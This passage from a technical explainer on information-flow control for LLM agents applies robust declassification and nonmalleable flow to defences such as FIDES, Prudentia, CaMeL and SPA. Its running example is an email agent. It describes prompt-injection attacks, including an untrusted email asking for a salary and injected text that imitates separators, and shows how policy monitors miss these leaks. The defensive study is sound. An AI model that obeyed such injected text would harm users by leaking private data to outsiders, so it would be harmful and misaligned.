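A version called MNC-L also keeps a cumulative budget. Let r̂(H) be the estimated risk from everything disclosed so far. A new disclosure d costs

max{0, r̂(H with d added) − r̂(H)}

The risk of each disclosure must stay below its own limit, and the total risk must not exceed a budget B. Suppose the risk estimate r̂ is the fraction of Ana's 20 slots that Lee knows. Each new yes/no answer then adds 0.05, a repeated answer adds nothing, and a budget of 0.25 allows five new answers. But if the agent always offers the earliest free slot, "slot 15" reveals the status of the first 15 slots and adds 0.75, so MNC-L would block it. The budget protects the calendar only if the risk estimate accounts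 for this inference.

If no candidate passes, a trusted broker can do the private computation and return only the result. Without a broker, the system sends nothing or asks the user. The contract stays attached to the message, and anything an agent derives from the message may have a narrower scope but not a wider one.

#### Results

The main experiment used 200 scenarios from MAGPIE, a benchmark in which several agents coordinate while some of them hold private information. Xu and colleagues ran each scenario on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for 600 runs per policy. They measured leakage by having five automated attackers try to infer the private information, first from the public result alone, then with the agents' internal messages and records as well. The table shows the largest increase in accuracy that any attacker gained from the internal material.

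| Policy | Tasks completed | Largest gain in attacker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Rewrite the message, with no later restrictions | 32.5% | 6.3 points |
| Short receipts only | 52.8% | 3.5 points |
| MNC without a budget | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| MNC-L | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| MNC-L with a broker | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

Sending only short receipts reduced the leak as much as MNC did without a budget, so most of this reduction comes from the restricted form of the messages. A second test held the released text fixed to measure the effect of the contract alone. With rewriting alone, 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding the text or retrieving it after expiry, went ahead. With MNC, 0.4% did, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived.

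A gap of this size is unsurprising, because a component that only rewrites text cannot stop anyone from forwarding it. An ordinary reference monitor is a more demanding comparison, and it let through 0.8%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking later operations at all, and less from the details of MNC's contracts.

Smaller budgets protected privacy better, but agents completed fewer tasks. With B = 0.1, agents completed 42.1% of tasks, and the largest attacker gain was 1.2 points. With B = 0.5, the figures were 54.8% and 3.5 points, and with B = 1 they were 56.7% and 4.8 points. Doubling the budget again, to B = 2, raised the largest attacker gain to 6.2 points without helping agents complete more tasks.

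Ana's request is more like the 400 cases in another test, where the recipient needs evidence derived from private data and a short receipt isn't always enough. Sharing everything completed 86.5% of these tasks but exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. MNC without a budget completed 68.4% and exposed forbidden information in 4.2%. MNC-L with a broker completed 80.4% and exposed forbidden information in 1.6%, handing 41.6% of the cases to the broker. A broker helps if Lee needs a calculation, but not if he needs Ben's explanation of why the date moved.

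### After an outside recipient has the message

Xu and colleagues assume that every channel in their study passes through the monitor. This can hold for a company's own agents, but Lee's mailbox is outside the company's control. The monitor can check the recipient, the fields and the expiry date before it sends the email. Afterwards, it can't stop Lee from forwarding the email to a competitor, keeping it past the expiry date or giving it to his own agent, so a "do not forward" condition in the contract works only if Lee chooses to follow it.

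Withdrawing the permission has the same limit. In an example from Li and Zhang, Alice rents a book and takes notes from half of it. When the rental ends, she loses access to the book but keeps her notes. Li and Zhang contrast this with a payment system that must erase a customer's card details after the transaction. That policy works because it governs the program that holds the copy, but Ana's company doesn't govern Lee's mail program. Lee's disclosure budget also shouldn't reset when a release expires, because he still knows what he has read.

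The company could send Lee a link to a page on its own server and close the page later. This would prevent further visits but not screenshots or copied text. An agreement with the supplier could forbid forwarding and give the company a legal remedy. The supplier could also run a monitor that enforces the same contracts. Both measures would depend on the supplier's cooperation. If the company can't tolerate a competitor learning how long a delay it would accept, Ben's remark has to be removed before the agent sends the email.

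## Robust declassification: attackers must not choose what is released

Robust declassification requires that an attacker can't influence whether the system releases information or which information it releases. Suppose Ana's company lets Lee have either the delivery date or the project status, and the agent picks one because of a line in E3, which a stranger sent. The message to Lee can satisfy every limit on content, recipient, component and timing, but it violates robust declassification because the stranger determined what Lee learned.

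### Passive and active attackers

A passive attacker only observes what the system makes public. An active attacker also supplies some of the data or code that the system uses. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, describe an attacker by what it can read and what it can change, which sorts data into four groups:

| | Attacker can't change it | Attacker can change it |
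|---|---|---|
| Attacker can read it | The company's public website | E3 |
| Attacker can't read it | E1 and E2 | A summary of all three emails |

The stranger writes E3, but Lee receives the agent's email. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) models an attacker as any set of colluding parties, so the stranger and Lee can count as one attacker who writes E3 and reads the agent's email.

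Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification in 2001. As Sabelfeld and Sands state the definition, if a passive attacker can't distinguish two memories that differ only in their secrets, then no active attacker can distinguish them either. The reviewer of a robust system only has to check what it releases when the attacker does nothing, because no attack will make it release more.

### A program with two secrets

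Myers and colleagues turn this into a condition on programs. They write a program c with holes, marked [•], where the attacker can insert code. Filling the holes with an attack a gives the complete program c[a]. The attacker's code may use only variables that the attacker can both read and change, and it can't declassify anything itself.

Let M₁ and M₂ be two initial memories, and let ≈ mean "looks the same to the attacker". The program is robust if, for all M₁, M₂, a and a′:

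if c[a] from M₁ ≈ c[a] from M₂, then c[a′] from M₁ ≈ c[a′] from M₂.

The definition requires that if two secrets look alike under one attack, they look alike under every other. It doesn't single out one attack as passive, because nobody knows in advance what a passive attacker's code does.

The following program fails the condition. Its variable u is public and untrusted, and the attacker can read "out":

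[•]
if u = 1 then out := declassify(date)
else out := declassify(salary)

Take two mailboxes with the same delivery date but different salaries.

| | M₁: 12 May, 84,000 | M₂: 12 May, 91,000 | Do they look alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a sets u to 1 | 12 May | 12 May | Yes |
| Attack a′ sets u to 0 | 84,000 | 91,000 | No |

An attacker can tell the mailboxes apart with the second attack but not with the first, so the program isn't robust. Delimited release accepts the program, because it permits the release of both the date and the salary and doesn't restrict who chooses between them. If trusted code set u after the hole, the attacker's value would have no effect and the program would be robust.

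### The decision and the data must both be trusted

Comparing every pair of memories under every pair of attacks is impractical, so Myers and colleagues enforce robustness with a type system. Its central rule allows a declassification only if two things hold:

- The decision is trusted: no untrusted data influenced whether the program reached that line.
- The data is trusted: no untrusted data influenced the value that the line releases.

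The two-secret program breaks the first requirement, even though the date and the salary both come from trusted emails. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) gives another example, in which a service keeps new data secret until an embargo ends. The service compares the end of the embargo with a request time supplied by the requester, who can get the data early by entering a time after the embargo ends.

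The second requirement matters when the program always reaches the declassification, as in this one:

[•]
out := declassify(draft)

The attacker can't affect the decision here, but the program releases the salary if the attacker can get it into the draft. The attacker doesn't need to read the salary to do this, so the proof by Myers and colleagues also covers attacks that move data between places the attacker can change but not read.

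Developers can easily build an agent that meets only the first requirement. Ana typed her request before the agent read any email, so the decision to email Lee is trusted. If the model then writes the summary with E3 in its input, the stranger may have caused it to include the salary. A monitor that checks only whether Ana asked for the email would allow it, but one that also checks the summary's label, ({Ana}, untrusted), would block it. A summary written from E1 alone would pass both checks.

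The type system also forbids attacker code wherever a secret affects whether that code runs. Otherwise the attacker could learn about the secret from seeing that the code ran, as with the "rich!" email about an account balance.

Ownership alone doesn't make a release robust. The decentralised label model lets a component with HR's authority release the salary even if a line in E3 triggered the release. Trust also depends on whose data is being released. Cecchetti and colleagues explain that, in a system with several parties, anyone a party distrusts should have no influence over the release of that party's secrets. Ben's email could therefore count as trusted for releasing the dates but not for releasing HR's salary data. An integrity label that lists possible authors can express this distinction, which a single trusted/untrusted mark can't.

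### Large releases and blocked releases

Some small programs show what the condition accepts. Here u is a number the attacker supplies, h is the salary, and the attacker sees every value assigned to "out" and "out2". The attacker's code runs before each program. The verdicts use Askarov and Myers's version of robustness, which compares what attackers learn as a program runs.

| Program | Robust? | Reason |
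|---|---|---|
| out := h | Yes | The attacker can't change what the program releases |
| out := (u < h) | No | The attacker chooses the threshold |
| out := h; out2 := (u < h) | Yes | The second line reveals nothing new |
| if u > 0 then out := h | No | The attacker decides whether the release happens |
| while u > 0 do nothing; out := h | Yes | The attacker can only make the program hang |

The first row shows the main limitation of robustness, which allows the release of the whole salary because the attacker has no influence over it. An agent that always sent Lee the full text of E1 and E2 would be robust too. Sabelfeld and Sands note that the definition treats any leak as intended unless an active attacker can affect it, so a "declassify" mark doesn't limit how much may be released. Robustness therefore has to be combined with a policy on content. Robustness would prevent a stranger from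 narrowing the selection behind an invoice total, but it would not prevent an agent from doing so by mistake.

The third row shows that the type system is stricter than the definition. It rejects the program because the second line releases a value that depends on u, although anyone who knows h can already work out the answer.

The last two rows are harder to reconcile, since the attacker can prevent the release in both. The program in the fourth row finishes normally without releasing h, but the one in the fifth never finishes, which Askarov and Myers treat as an attack on availability. Robustness does not protect against a stranger who keeps the dates from Lee by making Ana's agent hang.

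### Endorsing a checked input

The strict rule also forbids some useful programs, including the password check, because the guess comes from someone who may be an attacker. In the Harbour case, the company might be happy to let Lee request either the date or the status, but his email is untrusted, so a robust agent can't let it determine which he gets.

Endorsement solves this by marking the request as trusted after a check. Code could verify that Lee's request is exactly "date" or "status", endorse that one word, and then use it to choose the release. Askarov and Myers suggest the same approach for the embargo. The service may let the requester supply a time if it first checks that the time is in the past.

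Everything an endorsement check relies on must be trusted. Askarov and Myers show this with a program that endorses u if it equals u′, where the attacker controls both. The program violates their condition because the attacker can make the check succeed. An agent that endorses an address after finding it in Ana's contacts has the same problem if an incoming email can add a contact.

After an endorsement, the attacker has some influence, so Myers and colleagues use a weaker guarantee called qualified robustness. It treats an endorsed expression as if it could have any value, so the attacker's actual choice doesn't count against the program. Askarov and Myers call this treatment somewhat ad hoc. They also object that the guarantee is about possible outcomes, and that such guarantees can weaken when an implementation produces only some of them.

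One version of robustness compares only attacks that produce the same endorsed values, and requires those attacks to lead to the same releases. If one attacker requests "date" and another requests "status", the releases may differ. If both request "date" but a second line in one of the emails makes the agent add the status, the program violates this requirement.

### How an endorsement can hide a leak

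Both versions depend on someone endorsing the right things. The two-secret program becomes acceptable if it endorses u before using it, because the guarantee then no longer covers the attacker's choice of u. The attacker can still choose to release the salary, however. Because the endorsement authorises the attacker to choose any of the options, a content policy has to exclude the salary from them.

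A subtler problem arises when the program endorses a value that already contains a secret. Askarov and Myers's condition accepts

out := endorse(u < h)

where u is again the attacker's threshold and h the salary. If the salary is 84,000, every threshold below 84,000 gives the endorsed value "true" and the same public output. The condition compares only attacks with the same endorsed value, so it finds nothing wrong. But a threshold of 0 tells the attacker almost nothing, while a threshold of 83,999 shows that the salary is at least 84,000. The attacker has chosen what to learn, and the endorsement has removed that choice from the comparison.

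Sabelfeld and Sands propose a general test for declassification policies called non-occlusion, which requires that a permitted release not mask other leaks. They classify ordinary robust declassification as passing this test and qualified robustness as failing it.

An agent could make this mistake with a value that looks harmless. Suppose a quarantined model reads E2 and E3 and chooses a delivery slot, either "morning" or "afternoon". In E3, the stranger instructs it to choose "morning" if the salary exceeds 80,000. Code confirms that the answer is one of the two permitted words, endorses it and sends it to Lee. The word Lee receives therefore reveals whether the salary exceeds 80,000.

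### Transparent endorsement

Cecchetti and colleagues trace such leaks to a missing restriction on endorsement. They call a write opaque if someone who could have influenced the data can't read it. Transparent endorsement forbids endorsing such data. The slot in the last example depends on E2, which the stranger can't read, so the agent may not endorse the slot. If the quarantined model had received only E3, the stranger could have known everything the answer depended on, and the agent could endorse the answer after the check.

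In one example, a password checker has a "guess" variable that may hold secret data. Faulty or malicious code passes the stored password itself as the guess. The checker endorses the guess, compares the password with itself and reports a match, so an attacker who doesn't know the password gets in. Earlier type systems accept this code. The remedy is to require that the person guessing can read the guess. The stored password then can't flow into that variable, and anyone who submits the right password must know it.

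A sealed-bid auction can fail in the same way. Alice submits a bid of 500, labelled so that both she and Bob must agree before anyone sees it. Bob's program computes "Alice's bid plus 1" without showing him the result. The auctioneer endorses this as Bob's bid and opens both, and Bob wins with 501. Transparent endorsement prevents this because the auctioneer can't endorse a bid from Bob that depends on information he couldn't read. If each bid has a label that only its bidder controls, the auctioneer can endorse both safely.

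The third example comes from earlier work by Wittbold and Johnson. A program generates a secret random bit x, shows it to an insider, reads a bit y back and publishes x ⊕ y, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The random bit is supposed to hide y. But the insider can leak another secret bit z by sending y = z ⊕ x, because the program then publishes x ⊕ z ⊕ x = z. The program must endorse y before publishing a result based on it, but transparent endorsement forbids endorsing it because y is secret.

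The restriction doesn't stop an attacker from choosing the number that is compared with the salary h. It rejects endorse(u < h), but a program may endorse the public number u first and then declassify the comparison. The attacker learns the same thing, but the program's author has explicitly declassified a comparison with the salary, which a reviewer or a content policy can catch.

### Nonmalleable information flow

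Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification with transparent endorsement. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn an encrypted message into an encryption of a related message, much as Bob turns Alice's bid into his own.

The two conditions mirror each other. Declassification requires data that is trusted enough, and endorsement requires data that isn't too secret. For a single attacker, trusted code may do the following:

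| Data | Permitted operation |
|---|---|
| Secret and trusted | Declassify |
| Public and untrusted | Endorse |
| Secret and untrusted | Neither |

The last row applies to the summary of all three Harbour emails. An agent can't fix the summary's label by endorsing the summary and then declassifying it, because the endorsement is forbidden. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that, in their language, data that is both secret and untrusted always stays that way. If the agent needs something from E3, it has to extract and endorse that item before combining it with private emails.

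The formal definition compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two untrusted inputs.

| | Untrusted input 1 | Untrusted input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret 1 | t₁₁ | t₁₂ |
| Secret 2 | t₂₁ | t₂₂ |

Robust declassification compares runs within a column. If t₁₁ and t₂₁ look the same in public, then t₁₂ and t₂₂ must too. Transparent endorsement compares runs within a row. If t₁₁ and t₁₂ agree on trusted data, then t₂₁ and t₂₂ must too. Four runs are necessary because varying the secret shows whether the program releases something, and varying the untrusted input shows whether the attacker influenced the release.

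Cecchetti and colleagues prove each condition separately only for programs that don't use the other operation. An endorsed value is supposed to affect later releases, so different endorsed values can legitimately lead to different results. The combined definition therefore compares the runs event by event. It applies the first condition to an event only if the two untrusted inputs have produced the same trusted data up to then, and the second only if the two secrets have produced the same public data up to then. Every program that passes their type checker satisfies this definition, and they implemented the type checker's rules in a Haskell library.

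#### Inept attacks

These comparisons need an exception for attackers who do badly. Suppose Lee, who is part of the attacker in this example, proposes two delivery slots. The agent chooses between them based on a confidential yes/no entry in Ana's calendar, an entry the company is willing to reveal through the reply.

| Lee's proposal | Reply if the entry is "yes" | Reply if the entry is "no" |
|---|---|---|
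| Tuesday or Thursday | Tuesday | Thursday |
| Tuesday or Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |

The two entries look alike under the second proposal but not under the first, so the program fails the simple condition. Yet Lee can't make the agent reveal a different entry. By offering the same day twice, he only keeps himself from learning what the program would otherwise have told him. Cecchetti and colleagues call this an inept attack, and their definition doesn't count it against the program. Roughly, the definition ignores an input that hides a difference another input would have shown, provided that everything that is both public and trusted has been the same in all four runs.

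The earlier definition by Myers and colleagues has a simpler exception. An attacker who makes the program hang may observe less than a passive attacker, so the first half of the condition counts only runs that finish. Without this restriction, the hung runs would make all secrets look alike, and the condition would require secrets to look alike under every other attack too.

### Leaks through a program that stalls

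Ignoring runs that hang creates a different risk, because an observer can learn from the absence of output. If E3 causes Ana's agent to search forever when the salary exceeds 80,000, Lee learns something about the salary when no email arrives. Cecchetti (2025) points out in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* that such a channel can leak any amount of data, and does so easily if the system restarts whenever it hangs.

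His example is a phone app that shows nearby attractions. The app's code uses the exact location to draw a map but may tell its server only the region. It can stall for several reasons:

- A poor signal delays the location lookup, which reveals a little about where the user is.
- The server doesn't respond, which reveals nothing about the location.
- Malicious code hangs on purpose when the user is in a particular place.

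A strict rule that forbids all leaks through stalling would break the app, while the usual rule doesn't cover any of the three cases. Nonmalleable progress leakage allows the small leak from the poor signal and forbids the malicious one. It treats the fact that a program has continued as information, which the program may declassify or endorse under the same restrictions as other data, so an attacker can't control what a stall reveals.

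Cecchetti also gives a procedure that finds where a program needs to permit such leaks, and it uses as few permissions as possible. Developers can then review those points without searching for them by hand. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, verified all the theorems. Cecchetti knows of no earlier machine-checked proofs for robust declassification or nonmalleable information flow.

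### Robustness with two runs

The definitions so far start from noninterference and weaken it to allow releases. *The Duality of Information Flow* instead derives downgrading from a type system that keeps full noninterference. It also states robustness as a comparison of two runs, whereas nonmalleable information flow requires four. The proof assistant Lean has checked its results.

The system marks data and functions in two ways. A dependency records what has influenced a value, much like an ordinary label. An anti-dependency names something that must not influence any computation that uses the value. In one example, a neural network is vulnerable to manipulated input, so its function has an anti-dependency on "untrusted". The type checker lets a program call the function on a stored password but rejects a call on text from a user.

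For Harbour, a developer could put the same mark on the function that releases the dates. The type checker would then reject code that used E3 to decide whether to call the function, or that passed it text based on E3. It can enforce this only where it can detect the dependency, so the developer would have to mark as untrusted everything a language model writes after reading E3, including its choice of which function to call.

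## Robust release in agents that read untrusted text

Robust declassification requires that the stranger influence neither the decision to email Lee nor the text of the email. Agents built on information-flow control handle the decision well, but they often exempt the text from this requirement because a model has to read the emails to write it.

### Two policies for an external send

FIDES, the agent built by Costa and colleagues, can check a call against two policies. Kolluri and colleagues, whose agent Prudentia builds on FIDES, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

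- Trusted action: no untrusted data influenced the decision to make the call. In its general form, the policy also requires every argument of the call to be trusted.
- Permitted flow: everyone who can read the channel may read the data sent through it.

Permitted flow alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. E3 could make the agent send Ben the project dates unasked, though not to anyone outside their reader set. Trusted action alone lets the agent send private data to anyone, as long as untrusted data didn't influence the action. Costa and colleagues describe this as a form of robust declassification. They reason that a send to someone outside the reader set can happen only in a trusted context, so one can assume the user intended it.

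If the agent had to satisfy both policies, it could never send Lee the dates. Prudentia therefore requires only one of them for tools that send data out:

| Context in which the model chose the call | Every recipient may read the data | Some recipient may not |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Allow | Allow, as a declassification |
| Untrusted | Allow | Block |

Costa and colleagues tested the same either-or rule for emails, chat messages, new calendar events and additions to files. Adding participants to an existing event had to satisfy both policies.

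How much the rule protects depends on which arguments the trusted-action policy covers, and this varies within the FIDES paper:

| Where the policy appears | What must be trusted |
|---|---|
| General definition | The call and all its arguments |
| Example of a messaging tool | The call and the recipient |
| Tests on AgentDojo | The call |

Kolluri and colleagues require trust for each argument "that needs to be trusted", so whoever writes the policy decides which arguments those are. Only the general definition matches the type system of Myers and colleagues, which requires both the decision to release and the data released to be trusted. The other two versions don't require the body of the message to be trusted.

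The tested version also exempts the recipient from the requirement to be trusted. In one published run, a user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. Channel names are untrusted, so the agent keeps them in variables and passes one to the tool without reading it. The policy allows this because the decision to add Alice was trusted. Under the same policy, Ana's agent could send the summary to an address that a quarantined model had taken from E3.

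The either-or rule has a similar gap for links. In the tests, permitted flow fails if a message contains an untrusted link, because a link can carry private data to the server it points to. But a trusted call passes the rule even if permitted flow fails, so a link from E3 could still reach Lee in the summary.

### The Harbour request under three planners

Whether the call to the email tool counts as trusted depends on the planner, the part of the agent that controls what the planning model sees. FIDES treats user messages as trusted and public, so each run starts with the label (everyone, trusted).

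#### A planner that reads the emails itself

1. The model asks for a search on "Harbour". The call is (everyone, trusted).
2. The program adds all three emails to the conversation, whose label becomes ({Ana}, untrusted).
3. The model writes a summary and asks to send it to Lee. The call, Lee's address and the body all come from this conversation, so each carries the label ({Ana}, untrusted).

Both policies fail, and the agent can't send the email. Even Lee's address, which Ana typed, counts as untrusted because the model had E3 in its input when it copied the address.

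#### A planner that passes the emails as variables

1. The model asks for the same search.
2. The program stores the emails in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation stays (everyone, trusted).
3. The model asks to send the variable to Lee. The call and the address are (everyone, trusted). The program then fills in the emails, so the body is ({Ana}, untrusted).

If the trusted-action policy exempts the body, the agent sends the message, and Lee gets all three emails in full, including the salary. The model can't summarise the emails because it can't see their text, and Costa and colleagues instruct this planner to halt if it needs to look inside a variable.

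This send is nevertheless robust, because no version of E3 changes what Lee learns about E1 and E2.

#### A planner that has a quarantined model write the summary

1. The model asks for the search, and the program stores the emails in a variable.
2. The model asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The summary goes into a new variable with the label ({Ana}, untrusted).
3. The model asks to send the new variable to Lee. The call and the address are (everyone, trusted), and the body is ({Ana}, untrusted).

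| Planner | Call and address | Body | Trusted action, body checked | Trusted action, body exempt | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the emails | ({Ana}, untrusted) | ({Ana}, untrusted) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Passes variables | (everyone, trusted) | ({Ana}, untrusted) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Uses a quarantined model | (everyone, trusted) | ({Ana}, untrusted) | Fail | Pass | Fail |

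Only the planner with the quarantined model can send Lee a summary, and only if the policy exempts the body. Many tasks are like this one, with a fixed sequence of calls but some text that a model has to process along the way. Costa and colleagues put 47.5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 90% of its travel tasks in this category, so a policy that checked the body would stop the agent from completing many tasks.

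### How the stranger can choose what Lee learns

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email can manipulate the quarantined model. In their example, the email makes the model return an empty summary, and they suggest requiring trusted arguments where such manipulation matters. An empty summary only withholds information from Lee, but an email can also manipulate the model into giving him more information.

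The definition of robust declassification by Myers and colleagues makes this precise. The comparison below, which Costa and colleagues don't make, applies it to the planner with the quarantined model. It uses two mailboxes that differ only in the salary in E2, and two versions of E3. One version contains ordinary public text, and the other also contains a request to include the new hire's salary in any project summary. The comparison assumes that the quarantined model leaves the salary out unless E3 contains this request.

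| Version of E3 | Lee receives if the salary is 84,000 | Lee receives if the salary is 91,000 | Do the mailboxes look alike to Lee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | "Delivery is due on 12 May." | "Delivery is due on 12 May." | Yes |
| Request for the salary | "Delivery is due on 12 May. The new hire earns 84,000." | "Delivery is due on 12 May. The new hire earns 91,000." | No |

The mailboxes look alike under one version of E3 but not the other, so the release isn't robust. The monitor can't detect the problem because the call, address and body have the same labels in all four runs. Ana intended to email Lee, as the claim about FIDES assumes, but not to tell him the salary.

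The comparison can miss an attack if the quarantined model sometimes mentions the salary unprompted. Even if this happened in only 1% of runs, Lee's chances of receiving each message would already differ between the two mailboxes. These two versions of E3 would then no longer show a violation, even if the attack raised the rate to 90%. A useful measure for language models would have to compare how well Lee can tell the mailboxes apart under each version.

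E3 could work as an attack without containing an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes attacks that make an agent mistake data for a command from attacks that only influence its judgement. The stranger could ask an ordinary business question, such as whether the cost of the new hire still fits the Harbour budget. A model picking out the main points of the week might then include the salary in its summary.

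The paper proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data. This criterion is hard to apply here because a question about the budget could well be relevant to the project. Robust declassification gives a clearer rule. E3 may contribute its own public content to the summary, but it must not change what the summary reveals about E1 and E2.

Experimental evidence indicates that isolation doesn't make a quarantined model's answers reliable. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks on CaMeL, which also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. With CaMeL's flow policies off, the attacks succeeded in 25.0% of cases, down from 49.1% without CaMeL. The remaining attacks used planted text that imitated the separators between pieces of data, which led the quarantined model to extract the wrong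 values. Turning the policies on lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because the implementation lost the "untrusted" mark when the quarantined model extracted a value.

FIDES's perfect score on AgentDojo is weak evidence about robust release. The benchmark counted three successful attacks on FIDES with policies on, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real success. The outcomes they exclude as not being real prompt injections include changes to the agent's wording, such as an added recommendation to visit some place, which they argue neither redirect the plan nor violate confidentiality. This is reasonable for a travel tip shown to the user, but if the agent is sending a summary of private emails to someone outside the emails' reader set, a change in wording can disclose private data.

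### Explicit secrecy

The formal guarantee that Costa and colleagues give for their design is explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two states of the data that the tools can access, and let d₁ ~ d₂ mean that they look the same to an outsider. Let g describe the effect on this data of the steps the agent took in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that

d₁ ~ d₂ implies g(d₁) ~ g(d₂).

Noninterference compares two runs, so it also counts differences in what the agent decides to do. Explicit secrecy holds the steps of one run fixed and tests whether those steps move secret data to where the outsider can observe it.

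The guarantee therefore doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the choice of steps, such as what the arrival of the "rich!" email reveals about an account balance. It also doesn't cover what someone could learn from timing or the size of network packets. The formal model assumes that the language model always gives the same output for the same input.

Explicit secrecy concerns confidentiality, so it doesn't restrict how an attacker may influence a permitted release. It also doesn't hold for the Harbour email, because the either-or rule lets a trusted call override the reader sets. This allows the kind of direct flow from private data to an outsider that explicit secrecy is meant to exclude.

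### Keeping E3 out of the decision about content

An agent can avoid the injected salary by controlling what the quarantined model reads, limiting what that model returns, or having someone vouch for E3.

#### Selecting sources by a trusted query

Ana could ask for a summary of Ben's emails about Harbour. Ordinary code would then filter the emails by sender, and the quarantined model would read only E1. The body would be labelled ({Ana, Ben}, trusted), so the call would satisfy trusted action even if every argument were checked. The filter would also remove E2, which contains the salary.

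This requires Ana to know whose emails matter. It also requires a reliable sender field, and mail servers can help by authenticating addresses. If Ben has pasted part of a stranger's message into his email, that part is still untrusted.

The filter has to use something the stranger can't control, because he can get his email into the results of a search for "Harbour" by including the word. In Costa and colleagues' example, the user asks for a summary of the top three emails, and an outsider could push one of Ben's emails off such a list by sending a new one.

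In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a password reset link from their mailbox. FIDES failed to return the right one because the planner couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner could infer from the request which senders are acceptable.

#### Excluding untrusted sources

The agent can instead drop every untrusted email before summarizing the rest. FIDES, as tested, already partly does this, because it creates variables only for untrusted data. With the Harbour labels, E1 and E2 would go straight to the planning model, while E3 would stay in a variable. The planning model could then write the summary itself, and the summary would have the label ({Ana}, trusted).

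The stranger would not influence this summary, but the model could still include the salary by mistake, and the trusted-action policy would allow its release.

Exclusion also loses whatever is useful in E3. If the stranger works for the port and writes that the port will be closed on 12 May, the summary won't mention the closure. In some mailboxes, exclusion would leave nothing to summarise. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted throughout their tests if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. For example, they labelled the bodies of all emails as untrusted. They expect that accepting text only from trusted sources could make the agent significantly less useful.

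#### Summarising each source separately

The agent can also ask for three summaries, each written by a quarantined model that sees only one email, and have ordinary code join them. E3 then can't affect what the other two summaries contain.

| Part of the message | Label | Trusted action | Permitted flow to Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of E1 | ({Ana, Ben}, trusted) | Pass | Fail |
| Summary of E2 | ({Ana, HR}, trusted) | Pass | Fail |
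| Summary of E3 | (everyone, untrusted) | Fail | Pass |

Every part of the message satisfies one of the two policies. If the monitor applied the either-or rule to each part, checking the data as well as the call, it would allow the whole message. The release would be robust because the private parts depend only on trusted data and the part that the stranger influenced contains nothing private. If the monitor instead gave the joined text a single label, that label would be ({Ana}, untrusted), and the monitor would block the message.

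This design also allows the summary of E2, so Ana or a content policy still has to exclude the salary. Each extra query to the quarantined model adds time and cost. Separate summaries can't connect facts from different emails. If Ben gives 12 May as the delivery date and E3 says the port is closed that day, Lee receives both statements but no warning that they conflict.

#### Limiting the output

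If the quarantined model reads all three emails but can return only a delivery date and a status, the stranger can't make it write out the salary. He can still influence which of the permitted values the model picks, and that choice can carry information about E2. The release therefore isn't robust, but the possible damage is much smaller.

Trusted code of the kind described in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* could reduce it further by rejecting any date that doesn't appear in E1. If E1 contains two dates, there are four possible messages, so the stranger's choice can carry at most 2 bits, compared with 9.5 bits if the agent could send any date in the coming year. But he could still make the agent send the wrong date, such as the latest delivery date the company could accept.

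#### Endorsing E3

Ana could read E3 and endorse it. In Prudentia, the planning model can request the user's endorsement when it opens a variable, and if the user agrees, the text enters the conversation as trusted. To satisfy transparent endorsement, the agent must ask Ana before it combines E3 with private emails.

Endorsement preserves the information in E3, but it relies heavily on Ana's judgement. She would have to notice obvious commands and realise that a harmless-looking question about the budget could lead the agent to reveal the salary.

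Software could make the decision instead. Costa and colleagues mention systems that mark a document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has cleared it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. A classifier that looks for instructions could also miss the budget question. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that the component that raises a value's trust must be outside the language model and resist manipulation. It suggests that each permission to raise trust should cover only specific values or transformations. For Harbour, code could endorse the port's closure date after checking it against the port's official calendar, and leave the rest of E3 untrusted.

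| Remedy | Can E3 affect what Lee learns about E1 and E2? | Can the salary still go out? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Ben's emails | No | No | Ana must know which sources she needs |
| Exclude untrusted emails | No | Yes, by mistake | The summary omits E3 |
| Summarise each email separately | No | Yes, if the agent includes E2 | More queries, and no links between emails |
| Limit the output | Yes, within the permitted values | Only indirectly, through the choice of values | Lee gets no explanation |
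| Endorse E3 | Yes | Yes | Someone must judge the text correctly |

Selecting Ben's emails is the best choice for this request because Ana already knows he has the dates. If she also wants to pass on news from outside the company, the agent can add a separate summary of E3. Neither step requires anyone to decide whether E3 is malicious.

### Summaries stored for later

An agent that remembers earlier work can release an injected summary long after it read the emails. Suppose Ana asks on Monday for a Harbour summary for her own use, and the agent saves it. On Thursday she asks the agent to send "the Harbour summary" to Lee. If the agent has kept the text but not its label, the summary looks like trusted material from Ana's own files.

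SPA, the defence by Girrens and Wang, addresses this by storing each result with its label. When Ana makes a new request, the planning model sees a description of the stored summary but not its text. The model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and trusted code checks every flow in the plan. If the plan uses Monday's summary, SPA retrieves the summary's label with it. SPA never shows the results of a plan to the model that wrote it, so E3 can't alter the remaining steps.

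SPA also checks the integrity of every argument, including the body of an email. If the company required trusted input for its email tool, SPA would reject the plan to send Lee a summary based on E3.

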